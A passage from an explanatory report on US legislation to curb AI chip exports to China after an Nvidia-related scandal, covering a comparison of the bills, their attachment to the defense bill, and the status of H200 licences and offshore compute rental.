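| Chip Security Act | No, since the chips stayed where they were | Possibly, if the chips were online or someone checked the inventory | Cleared for the defence bill |
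| MATCH Act | No | No | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Yes, if Commerce used the power | No | Passed by the House only |

The scandal has improved the bills' chances. On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a developing consensus" on limiting chip exports to China. Scott first backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach them to the defense bill and that leaders expected to release the package within days. At the hearing that followed, Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the Overwatch Act, told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now claimed to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

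The package could still change. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 per cent. He seems to have given that estimate before Scott's approval, so it may now be too low. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. Delay is the more serious risk, because any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January has to start again.

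### Licences and sales since October

Nvidia's direct sales to China have stopped, and the company has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. No public evidence connects the halt to the affair. Nvidia gave no reason for it, and Beijing was already restricting imports.

There have been no public reports since October that the Commerce Department has revoked an H200 licence, refused a new one because of the scandal, or withdrawn the January policy. The ten approved Chinese companies are still formally allowed to buy the chip. The Overwatch Act, if it passes as described, would let Congress challenge new licences but would not ban H200 sales.

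The effect on offshore rental is likely to be larger. Chinese companies looked for more foreign capacity in early November, and within days the new rule made that capacity harder to supply. No licensing decisions for operators that already serve Chinese customers are public yet, so it is too early to tell whether the rule will cut those customers off or only add paperwork for their suppliers.
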